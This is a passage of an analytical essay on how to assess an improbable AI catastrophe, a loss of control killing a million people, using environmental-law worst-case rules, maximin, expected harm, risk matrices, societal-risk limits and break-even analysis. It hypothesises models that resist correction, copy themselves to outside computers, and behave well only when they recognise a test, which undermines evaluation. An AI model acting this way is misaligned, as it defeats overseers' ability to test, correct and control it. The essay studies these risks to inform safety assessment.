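The justices reversed this unanimously. NEPA requires agencies to describe environmental harm even under substantial uncertainty, but it doesn't prescribe a method, so the Council was free to change the one it had set. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the decision, the justices accepted that the old rule was in some respects more demanding, but thought the new one would serve the public better than a rule that distorted decisions by overemphasising "highly speculative harms". In the summary's words, NEPA prevents "uninformed -- rather than unwise -- agency action", so an agency may fully describe a possible catastrophe and still go ahead.

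*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes that the supertanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska less than six weeks before the decision and spilled over ten million gallons of oil. This was the kind of event that the Corps had dismissed as remote in Galveston, though it does not prove that a worst-case analysis would have prevented the accident or even described it well.

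The most useful case for Harm B arose from a utility's 2001 request to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to store spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California. Local campaigners wanted the Commission's environmental review to cover a terrorist attack. The Commission refused for four reasons: an attack was too remote from the licensing decision, its risk could not be determined, NEPA no longer required worst-case analysis, and a public process was the wrong place for security secrets. Judge Sidney Thomas (2006), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, rejected all four reasons.

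On the second reason, Thomas wrote that calling the risk "unquantifiable" missed the point. An analyst can study likely methods of attack, the plant's weak points and the possible releases of radiation without assigning them numerical probabilities. The Commission itself had written in 1983 that where data are thin, experts can give subjective numerical estimates or qualitative assessments. Nothing in NEPA allowed an agency to leave a possible consequence out of its analysis by calling the risk unquantifiable.

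The third reason confused improbable events with worst cases. A worst case is the extreme end of a range of outcomes, and an event isn't one merely because it is improbable. The campaigners had asked for the range of effects that an attack would be likely to have, which is a smaller and more manageable request than a worst-case analysis. Thomas found the Commission inconsistent on remoteness, because it was conducting a "top to bottom" security review against terrorism while maintaining that terrorism was too speculative to assess.

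The ruling still let agencies leave some risks out of their analysis. Thomas applied the same test as an earlier case, *No GWEN*, in which opponents of a military communications system had argued that it would make nuclear war more likely and would be a primary target in such a war. The Ninth Circuit had found both claims too "remote and highly speculative" to need discussion.

The 2006 ruling also changed little in practice. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) reports that the Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about a reactor in New Jersey, so the Commission's duty depended on where a plant was. After the Commission wrote a supplementary assessment for Diablo Canyon, the campaigners challenged that too, but Thomas (2011), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*, rejected the challenge. The Ninth Circuit's *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016) applied the 2006 ruling to a Navy site in downtown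 San Diego and found that the Navy had done enough.

The 1986 wording stayed in force, with light edits and a new section number, until 2025. In January of that year President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order under which the Council had made its regulations binding, and the Council removed all of them effective 11 April. NEPA remains in force, and since a 2023 amendment it has expressly referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. But each agency now follows its own procedures, and there is no longer a government-wide rule about improbable catastrophes. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an impact statement covers. The 2006 ruling rests largely on NEPA and not on the Council's regulations, so it probably still binds agencies in the Ninth Circuit, although judges there have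 less freedom to enforce it.

### Would loss of control pass either test?

Both rules applied to federal agencies, not companies, and to harms that result from changes in the physical environment. Neither was written for AI, but they are the most developed legal tests for assessments of unlikely disasters, and several American AI laws now have their own tests of what is "foreseeable".

Harm B would very probably have met the 1978 test, because information about it is missing, that information matters to the decision, and nobody knows how to obtain it (step 3). The harm's low probability would not have excused the assessor from analyzing it. The assessor would still have needed a base of information, which could come from tests of whether models deceive their operators or resist correction, just as it came from information about tides and currents in Galveston.

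The analogy is imperfect, because everyone in the Galveston case agreed that a tanker could lose its cargo and that this would wreck the bay. With B, people dispute whether the event can happen at all, so B is closer to the herbicides. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the belief of a credible minority of scientists would have been enough to require a worst-case analysis, and its statement of probability would have included the three expert estimates, which range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million a year.

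The 1986 test is harder, and the answer depends on which part of B the assessor examines. B has at least three stages: a model acts against its operators' instructions, the operators can't regain control, and a million people die as a result. Researchers can study the first by experiment and publish the results for others to check, so a description of it could meet all three conditions. Evidence on the second is indirect. The third rests mainly on argument about what a very capable system could do. The 1986 rule did allow "theoretical approaches" if scientists generally accepted them, but a sceptical official could reply that a young field has few such approaches.

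Disagreement among experts would not disqualify B, since the rule required agencies to report responsible opposing views, but added detail might. Each extra step in a story (the model copies itself to a particular data centre, then obtains a particular pathogen) makes it more vivid but also more conjectural. The request that succeeded at Diablo Canyon was for a range of effects, and an assessor of B would do well to follow that example by describing several ways of losing control and several scales of harm rather than a single plot.

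It also matters who does the assessing. For the benefits agency, B resembles the nuclear war in *No GWEN*, because the claim would be that one office's use of a model raises the chance of a global disaster. A court would probably have called that speculative. The model's developer would have a much weaker case for calling it speculative. A company that employs people to prevent loss of control, and publishes plans for doing so, would struggle, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, to argue that the danger is too remote to write about.

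### Deciding by the worst case

Even at its strictest, American law required agencies only to describe the worst case, and they could still accept it. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that the worst case should determine the decision. The formal version of this rule, maximin, selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In symbols, if *v*(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking action *a* when the world is in state *s*, maximin selects the *a* with the largest minimum of *v*(*a*, *s*) over all *s*.

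Suppose a developer can release a model now or hold it back for a year of safety work that would reliably fix any problem. If the model is controllable, releasing it now gains a year of benefits. If it isn't, releasing it now kills a million people. Holding it back means losing the year's benefits either way. Maximin favours holding it back, whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, because it compares only the worst outcome of each option. This makes it much stronger than a severity-first rule, which sorts harms by severity and then considers probability.

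Maximin is absurd as a rule for all decisions. The economist John Harsanyi (1975) imagined someone in New York who can take a dull job there or fly to an excellent one in Chicago. The plane might crash, so under maximin the person should take the dull job. Defenders of maximin therefore limit it to special conditions, which the philosopher John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental dangers in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006).

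Gardiner's aim was to rescue the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious threat before science has established it. Critics say that the principle is either too vague to guide anyone or so strict that it forbids everything. Gardiner answers that in a limited set of cases it amounts to maximin, and that in those cases maximin is reasonable. Applied to B, the argument goes:

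1. The outcome is catastrophic and nobody can reverse it.
2. Nobody can estimate its probability reliably.
3. Avoiding it costs comparatively little, so that people care little about what they give up.
4. Therefore people should choose the option that avoids it.

Gardiner adds the condition that the threat must be realistic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, yet he accepts something close to this argument. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic risks that nobody can assign probabilities to, and he develops it in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Sunstein gives more weight than Gardiner to the costs of precaution and the dangers it creates.

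#### Is the outcome catastrophic and irreversible?

Sunstein observes that irreversibility is everywhere. Every death is irreversible, and so is a decision not to build something that would have saved lives. The first premise would exclude nothing if it covered all of these.

The reply is to restrict the premise to outcomes that people could hardly accept for any gain. A million deaths would be such an outcome, but a model that nobody can switch off and that does very little would not, so the argument works for B but not for loss of control in general. An assessor who wants to use the argument has to describe both the loss of control and the harm that follows, and the evidence is thinnest for that later stage.

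#### Is the probability really unknown?

Total ignorance is rare. The three experts' estimates for B differ by a factor of ten thousand, but all are 1 in 1,000 a year or less. That is useful information, and a rule that discards it looks wasteful. The rule also gives odd results when knowledge improves, because the argument would no longer apply once there was a single reliable estimate, and the decision might abruptly reverse.

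Gardiner's condition is weaker than total ignorance, though. It requires only good reason to distrust the available estimates, and a ten-thousand-fold spread between them is a good reason. An official who trusts the range but no figure within it can compromise by judging each option by the least favourable probability in the range, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. For B, that means acting as though the 1 in 1,000 estimate were correct. This seems more sensible than full maximin, but it does use probabilities, and it bases the decision on the most worried expert's estimate.

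Sunstein worries instead that people ignore probabilities even when they have them, which he calls "probability neglect". In an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty, the figures were $1 and $18. Probability mattered less to people when the outcome stirred stronger emotions. A worst-case analysis is likely to stir emotions, so the probability clause in the 1978 rule may have done less than the Council hoped.

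This counts against using vivid descriptions to make decisions. It is a weaker objection to Gardiner, who ignores probabilities only where they are untrustworthy and explains why. Sunstein acknowledges that people also make the opposite mistake of treating a small risk as if it were zero. An official who leaves B off a form may be making that mistake.

#### Is avoiding it cheap?

Sunstein's best-known argument against this premise is that doing nothing has a worst case too, and so does every precaution. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A government that holds back a powerful AI model may delay a cure for a disease, or leave the lead to a less careful developer whose model then escapes control. If every option carries some risk of catastrophe, a principle that forbids taking such a risk rules out every option.

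Maximin can still guide a decision when one option's worst case is clearly worse than the other's. A million deaths is far worse than a year's delay in paying benefits more efficiently. But if holding back could also lead to a million deaths, because a rival releases an equally dangerous model, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. Gardiner would say that the third condition has failed and the principle doesn't apply. That keeps the principle consistent but excludes many of the decisions that people most want help with.

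The premise also rests on an unstated assumption that the precaution would work. The benefits agency would give up little by declining to use an AI agent, but this would hardly change the odds of B. Holding back the model might well make a difference, but it could cost the developer billions of dollars and deprive people of whatever good the model would have done. Neither precaution fits the argument neatly. The argument probably applies best to modest measures by developers, such as better monitoring or a reliable way to shut the model down.

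#### Is the threat realistic?

Without Gardiner's extra condition, the conjecture objection is more serious for maximin than for impact statements. An invented catastrophe wastes pages in an impact statement, but under maximin it would determine the decision, and a second invented catastrophe could reverse it. For example, one person can always imagine that releasing a model kills everyone, and another can imagine the same result from not releasing it.

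Gardiner's term "realistic" serves the same purpose as the Council's "credible scientific evidence". It seems to bring probability back in, because calling a threat realistic means judging that its probability isn't negligible. But that judgement is much easier to make than a numerical estimate. The Ninth Circuit could decide that an attack on a nuclear plant was not "remote and highly speculative" without choosing between a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. An assessor could judge B in the same way.

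Maximin also ignores reductions in the chance of the worst case. This matters more once an organisation has accepted that B is realistic and wants to act, because most available safeguards make a disaster less likely without ruling it out. If better monitoring cut the annual chance of B from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the worst case would still be a million deaths, so maximin would not count the monitoring as an improvement.

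## Weighing harms by their probability

Unlike maximin, expected harm accounts for the benefit of monitoring. If Harm B, the loss of control that kills a million people, has an annual chance of 1 in 1,000, its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Monitoring that cuts the chance tenfold reduces that toll by 900. An assessor can compare that reduction with the price of the monitoring or with the damage from a different harm. But the calculation requires a probability, and the three expert estimates for B differ widely.

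### Expected harm

Gasiola and colleagues, who call it "expected risk", give the standard formula:

expected harm = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

*E* is a possible event, *P*(*E*) is its probability and *s*(*E*) is its severity. The Σ means that the assessor does the multiplication for every event and adds up the results. B is a single event with a severity of one million deaths:

| Annual probability of B | Expected deaths a year |
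|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

To rank B against Harm A, the benefits agency's 1,000 or so wrongful refusals a year, the assessor needs a common unit. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 wrongful refusals are as bad as one death, so that A is equivalent to one death a year. B is then 1,000 times as bad as A on the first estimate, ten times as bad on the second, and a tenth as bad on the third. B ranks above A if its annual probability is more than 1 in a million, and nobody has measured whether it is.

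How many refusals should count as equal to one death is also debatable, but the agency can at least ask claimants how a refusal affects them. It cannot learn the probability of B from an audit or survey.

An assessor who trusts the three experts equally could average their estimates. The average is about 337 expected deaths a year, and about 99% of it comes from the most worried expert. Even if the assessor gave that expert a weight of only 1%, the estimate would contribute ten deaths a year. So a rare catastrophe can still count heavily in a calculation of expected harm, but it tends to get little weight when the assessor picks one low "best guess" and ignores the rest of the range.

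An average also doesn't show how the deaths are distributed over time. On the middle estimate, B has the same expected harm as a machine that kills ten people every year. Inspectors can study the machine's accidents and improve it. B would most likely cause no deaths for thousands of years and then a million at once, with no earlier accidents to learn from.

### Which event, and over what period

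Even if the chance that one interaction with a model causes a disaster is only one in a billion, the chance of at least one disaster over a billion interactions is about 63%. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance per interaction and *n* is the number of interactions.

The formula assumes that the interactions are independent. This is doubtful for loss of control, because every interaction involves the same model. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a hidden tendency to escape its operators, and that only a model with this tendency ever escapes, on average once in a million interactions. The average chance per interaction is again one in a billion. Over a billion interactions, however, a model with the tendency will almost certainly escape, so the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 63%. An assessor can't convert a risk per interaction into a risk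 per year without saying what could go wrong and whether the failures share a cause.

Gasiola and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act leaves the event undefined. They focus mostly on small harms that add up, such as the effect of each social media post on a user's mental health, but the same ambiguity affects B. For B, the most informative event is probably "at least one loss of control that kills a million people, anywhere, within a year", counted across all the model's users.

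Rare events raise a further problem, because people disagree about what a probability is. A frequentist, who derives probabilities from observed frequencies, may say that an event absent from the data has a probability of zero. A Bayesian starts with a prior estimate and adjusts it as evidence comes in, so an event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero. Gasiola and colleagues think this disagreement allows "risk hacking". A company that takes the frequentist view has a reason to collect as little data as possible, because if it observes no harm, it can report a probability of zero. Multiplying severity by that probability then gives a risk of zero, however severe the harm would be.

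They recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations. An assessor could also report the upper end of the plausible range, which is more cautious, or the lower end, which spares companies from rules they may not need. For B, these choices produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten thousand, so a single figure is little use unless the assessor explains which choice produced it.

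### What "combination" could mean in the AI Act

Gasiola and colleagues think the obvious reading, multiplying probability by severity, has a "blind spot" because an extremely severe harm can end up in the lowest risk class if its probability is small enough. If a regulator intervened only above 50 expected deaths a year, for example, it would not act on B, which would come to ten on the middle estimate.

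A second reading is a balancing analysis, similar to a cost-benefit study. The regulator considers the expected risk without any rules, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far rules would reduce the risk, and what they would cost companies and public bodies. It then chooses the lightest classification that leaves an acceptable balance. This analysis includes factors that multiplication omits, but it still uses expected risk and therefore still depends on the unknown probability of B.

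The regulator can also consider severity and probability one at a time. Under a severity-first rule, it discards harms below some level of severity and estimates probability only for the rest. A probability-first rule does the reverse. B easily passes the severity filter, but A might not. A probability-first regulator would keep A, which happens about a thousand times a year, and would probably discard B before anyone estimated how many people it could kill.

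Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies the severity-first rule, combined with balancing. Their main evidence is the Act's list of prohibited practices. The Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban doesn't depend on how likely harm is. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III also have severe impacts. Probability becomes relevant afterwards, when a company may argue under Article 6(3) that its particular system poses no significant risk.

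This is a plausible account of how the Act sorts systems, but the evidence for it has little bearing on rare disasters. Lawmakers may have left probability out of the ban because scanning every face in a crowd is certain to intrude on privacy, rather than because they considered probability secondary. The Act also classifies systems largely by their purpose, whereas loss of control could arise from a general-purpose model in almost any use.

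A severity-first rule would still help with B, because an official would have to record how bad B would be before dropping it. The rule would not settle what happens next. Gasiola and colleagues accept that a very low probability can move a system to a lower risk class, but add that some regulation may still be justified. Someone would still have to decide whether a probability of 1 in 10 million is "very low" when the harm is a million deaths.

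### Harm B on a risk matrix

Many organisations rank harms with a risk matrix and never multiply probability by severity. The matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and a harm's priority depends on the cell it falls in. The British government's National Risk Register, its public list of the most serious dangers to the country, is a well-documented example. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), officials score likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious acts. The lowest of the five likelihood bands is anything below 0.2%.

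The impact scale in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* also has five levels. Level 1 covers one to eight deaths, the upper limit rises fivefold with each level to 1,000 at level 4, and level 5 covers any higher toll. Officials score impacts mainly within the UK, but even if B's million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, roughly 8,000 would be in the UK, well above the level 5 threshold.

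If B counts as an accident, its place on the grid is:

| Annual probability of B | Chance over five years | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.005% | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 0.00005% | 1 | 5 |

The second and third estimates differ by a factor of a hundred but fall in the same cell. The impact scale compresses B just as much, since a disaster that killed 1,001 people in Britain would also score 5. A failure of the drinking water supply scores 5 too, because officials raised it to that level in the 2026 edition.

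Both scales work reasonably well in the middle, where each band is about five times the last. They fail for B, which belongs in the lowest likelihood band and the highest impact band, because the first has no lower limit and the second has no upper limit. If officials continued the fivefold steps, a million deaths would be level 9, and they would need to replace the lowest likelihood band with about six bands to tell B's three estimates apart.

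The open-ended bands can also reverse a ranking. At its highest estimate, B has a 0.5% chance of happening over five years and 5,000 expected deaths. A hypothetical disaster with a 20% chance of killing 1,500 people has 300 expected deaths. Both score 5 for impact, but B scores 2 for likelihood and the hypothetical disaster scores 4, so the grid ranks B lower even though its expected toll is nearly 17 times as high.

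#### Dangers that never reach the grid

B might not be assigned a cell at all. Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, which the 2026 guide defines as the worst plausible version after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". Some earlier editions also had numerical cut-offs. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1*, from the mid-2010s, covered only emergencies with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. B's middle estimate is almost exactly 1 in 20,000 over five years, so whether anyone assessed it would have depended on a slight revision to that estimate.

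A later description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), lists reasons for setting a risk aside for future review. One is a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years, which would exclude B on its lowest estimate. The document also gives this threshold as "0.00001 %", which is 1 in 10 million and would keep B in. Somebody presumably added a percent sign to a decimal, but the mistake shows how easily people can misstate very small probabilities, even when setting the threshold for which risks to include.

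British officials deal with loss of control outside the main *National Risk Register*. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a written parliamentary question about whether the next register would include it. He replied that the register refers to AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency, and that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that ordinary assessments of probability and impact work less well for chronic risks. That is reasonable for a gradual loss of jobs or skills, but loss of control could be sudden, and the main register is the one that emergency planners use.

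#### Cox's criticisms and the replies

The standard critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008). Cox examined the mathematics of matrices and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give identical ratings to very different risks, which he calls "range compression", and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Two users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge which category an uncertain consequence belongs in.

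His harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than a random choice when the frequency and severity of risks are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe ones are rarer. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains the paper for project managers, notes that such mixtures of risks are common. An official ranking a frequent, mild harm like A against a rare, severe one like B faces this kind of mixture.

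Risk matrices don't always err in the same direction. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the first would arguably rate "medium" and the second "high", although the first adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. This matrix overrates the rarer, larger spill, whereas the British grid underrates B.

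In a later version of the same standard, the bottom probability band can hide differences in severity. According to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, catastrophic, critical and marginal harms are all rated "medium" if they are "improbable". Example figures for an earlier version set the limit for "improbable" at one in a million, so B, at 1 in 10 million, would qualify. A million deaths would then have the same priority as an equally unlikely marginal harm.

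Practitioners have defended risk matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, grants that matrices have many limitations and can produce misleading ratings when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. In another reply, he objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example and that the paper lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Clearer definitions would help with disagreements between users, but they would not help B much, since the British bands have precise numerical limits and still put two very different estimates in one cell.

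The British register has a better answer to part of the criticism. Officials give each score a confidence rating and draw lines from the plotted dot to show their uncertainty, so a reader could see that B might belong in either of two columns. They also use the register to plan for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or power cuts, and the exact order of the risks matters less for that. But such planning is for coping with a disaster, and for B, deciding how much to spend on prevention matters more.

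Krisper wants assessors to replace matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions throughout. For B, this would preserve both the million deaths and the spread between the experts' estimates, but the resulting distribution would be so wide that the decision would still depend on how much caution the official thought appropriate.

### Limits that tighten as the death toll rises

Safety regulators for chemical plants and similar sites have long dealt with accidents that are rare but could kill many people. One measure they use is individual risk, the annual chance that a particular person dies. This measure can make a catastrophic AI failure look like a tiny risk. Even if a failure that would kill a million people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the average annual risk for each of the world's eight billion people would be about 1 in 8 million.

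Regulators also consider societal risk, which depends on how many people one accident could kill. They usually plot the number of deaths against the frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people, with a sloping line to mark the limit. Suppose the limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is one every 10,000 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for accidents that kill a million or more is one every 100 million years. Some limits are steeper, so that one accident with 100 deaths counts as worse than 100 accidents with one death each. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, the limit for a million or more deaths would be one accident every trillion years.

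All three estimates for B exceed the less strict limit, the lowest by a factor of ten. The experts' disagreement therefore does not change the result, whereas it does under expected harm or a matrix. But no developer could currently show that it had met the limit, because nobody can demonstrate a probability below 1 in 100 million for an event like B. There is also no obvious reason to extend a limit set for chemical plants to disasters ten thousand times larger, and a regulator would have to decide whether the limit applied to each model or to the whole industry.

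British practice is less strict than a fixed line on a graph. It follows the ALARP principle, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues describe its three ranges of risk. Risks in the top range are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances, and those in the bottom range need no special action. For risks in the middle range, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Novelli and colleagues think the AI Act's risk levels are compatible with this scheme.

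The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has separate diagrams for individual and societal risk. But its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites with major chemical hazards, says HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. It asks operators to take cheap measures voluntarily. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, however, quotes a principle that any judgement of gross disproportion between the cost of a measure and the risk it reduces should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Under that principle, a large death toll affects how much an operator should spend but is not an automatic reason to close the site.

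In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) doubt that estimates for rare AI catastrophes can mark a clear line, since they tend to produce a very broad range. They still want developers of frontier models to make the estimates, and recommend a safety margin. One suggestion is to compare the upper end of the range, rather than the average, with the limit. For B that means using 1 in 1,000 a year. The developer would then have a reason to do research that narrows the range, because ignorance would count against it, instead of in its favour as under the frequentist reading that Gasiola and colleagues warn about.

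### How likely would B have to be?

Break-even analysis turns the calculation round. The assessor takes the price of a safeguard and works out how likely the harm must be for the safeguard to pay for itself. The White House budget office recommended this approach to American agencies in a 2003 circular, for cases where they can't quantify an important benefit. The formula is:

*p** = *C* ÷ (*r* × *N* × *V*)

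*C* is the annual cost of the safeguard, *r* is the share of the probability it removes, *N* is the number of deaths, and *V* is the value placed on preventing one death. *p** is the break-even probability.

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs 50 million a year and halves the annual probability of an AI failure that would kill a million people. If each life is valued at 10 million, the failure counts as a loss of 10 trillion, so the safeguard's expected annual benefit is 5 trillion times the original probability. The safeguard breaks even if that probability is 1 in 100,000.

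That is also the middle estimate. The safeguard is worth 5 billion a year, a hundred times its cost, if the most worried expert is right, but only 500,000 a year, 1% of its cost, if the least worried is right. The developer's staff still have to agree on whether the probability of B is above or below 1 in 100,000, but they don't need to agree on the exact probability.

For many safeguards, the experts wouldn't need to agree even on that. A measure that halves the probability of B is worth its cost on all three estimates if it costs less than 500,000 a year, and on none of them if it costs more than 5 billion. Their disagreement matters only for measures that cost something in between. That range is very wide, but a reliable shutdown procedure might well cost less than 500,000 a year.

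The method replaces one unknown with another, because nobody has measured how much a given safeguard reduces the chance of B. If the safeguard in the example removes only 5% of the probability instead of half, the break-even point rises to 1 in 10,000, and the middle estimate no longer justifies the safeguard. Safeguards also overlap. If a second one halves the remaining probability, it removes only a quarter of the original, so at the same price it breaks even at 1 in 50,000.

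The value of a life is contestable too. Economists usually derive it from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. Multiplying it by a million assumes that a million deaths at once are a million times as bad as one, with nothing added for the collapse of a health service or a government. People who object on principle to trading lives for money will reject the calculation at any figure. The developer also pays for the safeguard, while nearly all the people it protects are outsiders, so a safeguard can pass the test and still look like a loss to the developer.

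The ALARP principle would also change the answer, because it requires spending beyond the break-even point until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If, for illustration, "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times the benefit, the principle would require the 50 million safeguard at any probability above 1 in a million.

The death toll is the easiest input to abuse. If loss of control killed all eight billion people, the same safeguard would break even at about 1 in 800 million a year, so someone who wants it adopted can strengthen the case by describing a worse disaster. The Council on Environmental Quality made the same complaint when it abandoned worst-case analysis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However small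 the probability that the promise is true, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it. An assessor can guard against this by asking for evidence for the toll as well as the probability, and by calculating the break-even point for several tolls.

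## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

For a break-even calculation, an assessor only has to judge whether the annual probability of Harm B is above or below a given figure. That judgment still requires evidence, and no frontier model has ever escaped human control and killed a million people. The evidence developers do have is a large number of tests and ordinary tasks in which nothing terrible happened.

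### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, and each task has the same unknown probability of failure, *p*. The probability of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% confidence upper bound of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

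Three million clean tasks are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of one per million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record can't show that. At one failure per million, the benefits agency, which handles 100,000 claims a year, would have a failure about once a decade. A developer whose customers run a billion tasks a year would have about a thousand failures a year. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model for which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to get the model to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would include about a hundred.

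The bound is even weaker when the assessor counts years instead of tasks. An assessor would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out the highest expert estimate for B, which is 1 in 1,000 a year. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual probabilities above 53%.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If testers never give a model the chance to copy itself to an outside computer, a clean record is no evidence about what it would do with that chance. More tests of the same kind would lower 3/*n* without making the tests any more like real use.

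A model that recognises tests is harder to deal with, because it may behave unrealistically even in a realistic test. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that red teams, who attack a model to find its faults, increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it mistakes only 1% of three million tests for real work. Then only those 30,000 tests count, and the upper bound on its probability of failure rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests provide no bound.

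### Extrapolating from small samples

The 3/*n* bound uses only the fact that the model did not fail. Researchers can sometimes also measure how close it came to failing. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so they can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's "elicitation probability" and uses the highest values in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest value in a much larger one.

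The forecast relies on the risk from the worst query rising in a regular way as the sample grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁹ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If the pattern holds, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, to 4 for 10,000 queries (1 in 10,000) and about 2.7 for 100,000 (roughly 1 in 500). In practice, the researchers transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values and extend it.

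Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of forecasts of the single worst query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. This accuracy is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, although underestimates could lead it to release a dangerous one.

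The method assumes that the sampled queries and later queries come from the same distribution. It also depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on real users' prompts labeled "toxic", and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low.

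They show that this happens whenever the sample lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in real use. A better forecasting formula wouldn't necessarily help, because a model's behaviour on common inputs may reveal little about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose instead training the model until forecasts from small samples are accurate. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must never reveal a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. It also lowered the worst-case risk, so the models did not become more predictable just by being uniformly dangerous.

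For B, such forecasts could help with the first stage, in which a model acts against its operators' instructions. Researchers would need to score how close the model came to doing so, using a sample that included the rare situations in which it might. Extrapolating from those scores would give no information about whether the operators could then regain control or how many people would die.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

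Engineers faced the limits of testing long before AI. Wisakanto and colleagues mention aviation requirements to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need three billion failure-free hours to show this by testing alone, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break an accident into a sequence of events, estimate the probability of each and combine the results.

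Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and industries such as nuclear power and chemical manufacturing adopted it. For a nuclear plant, analysts identify the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how probable each one is, so that engineers can add protection where it helps most. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

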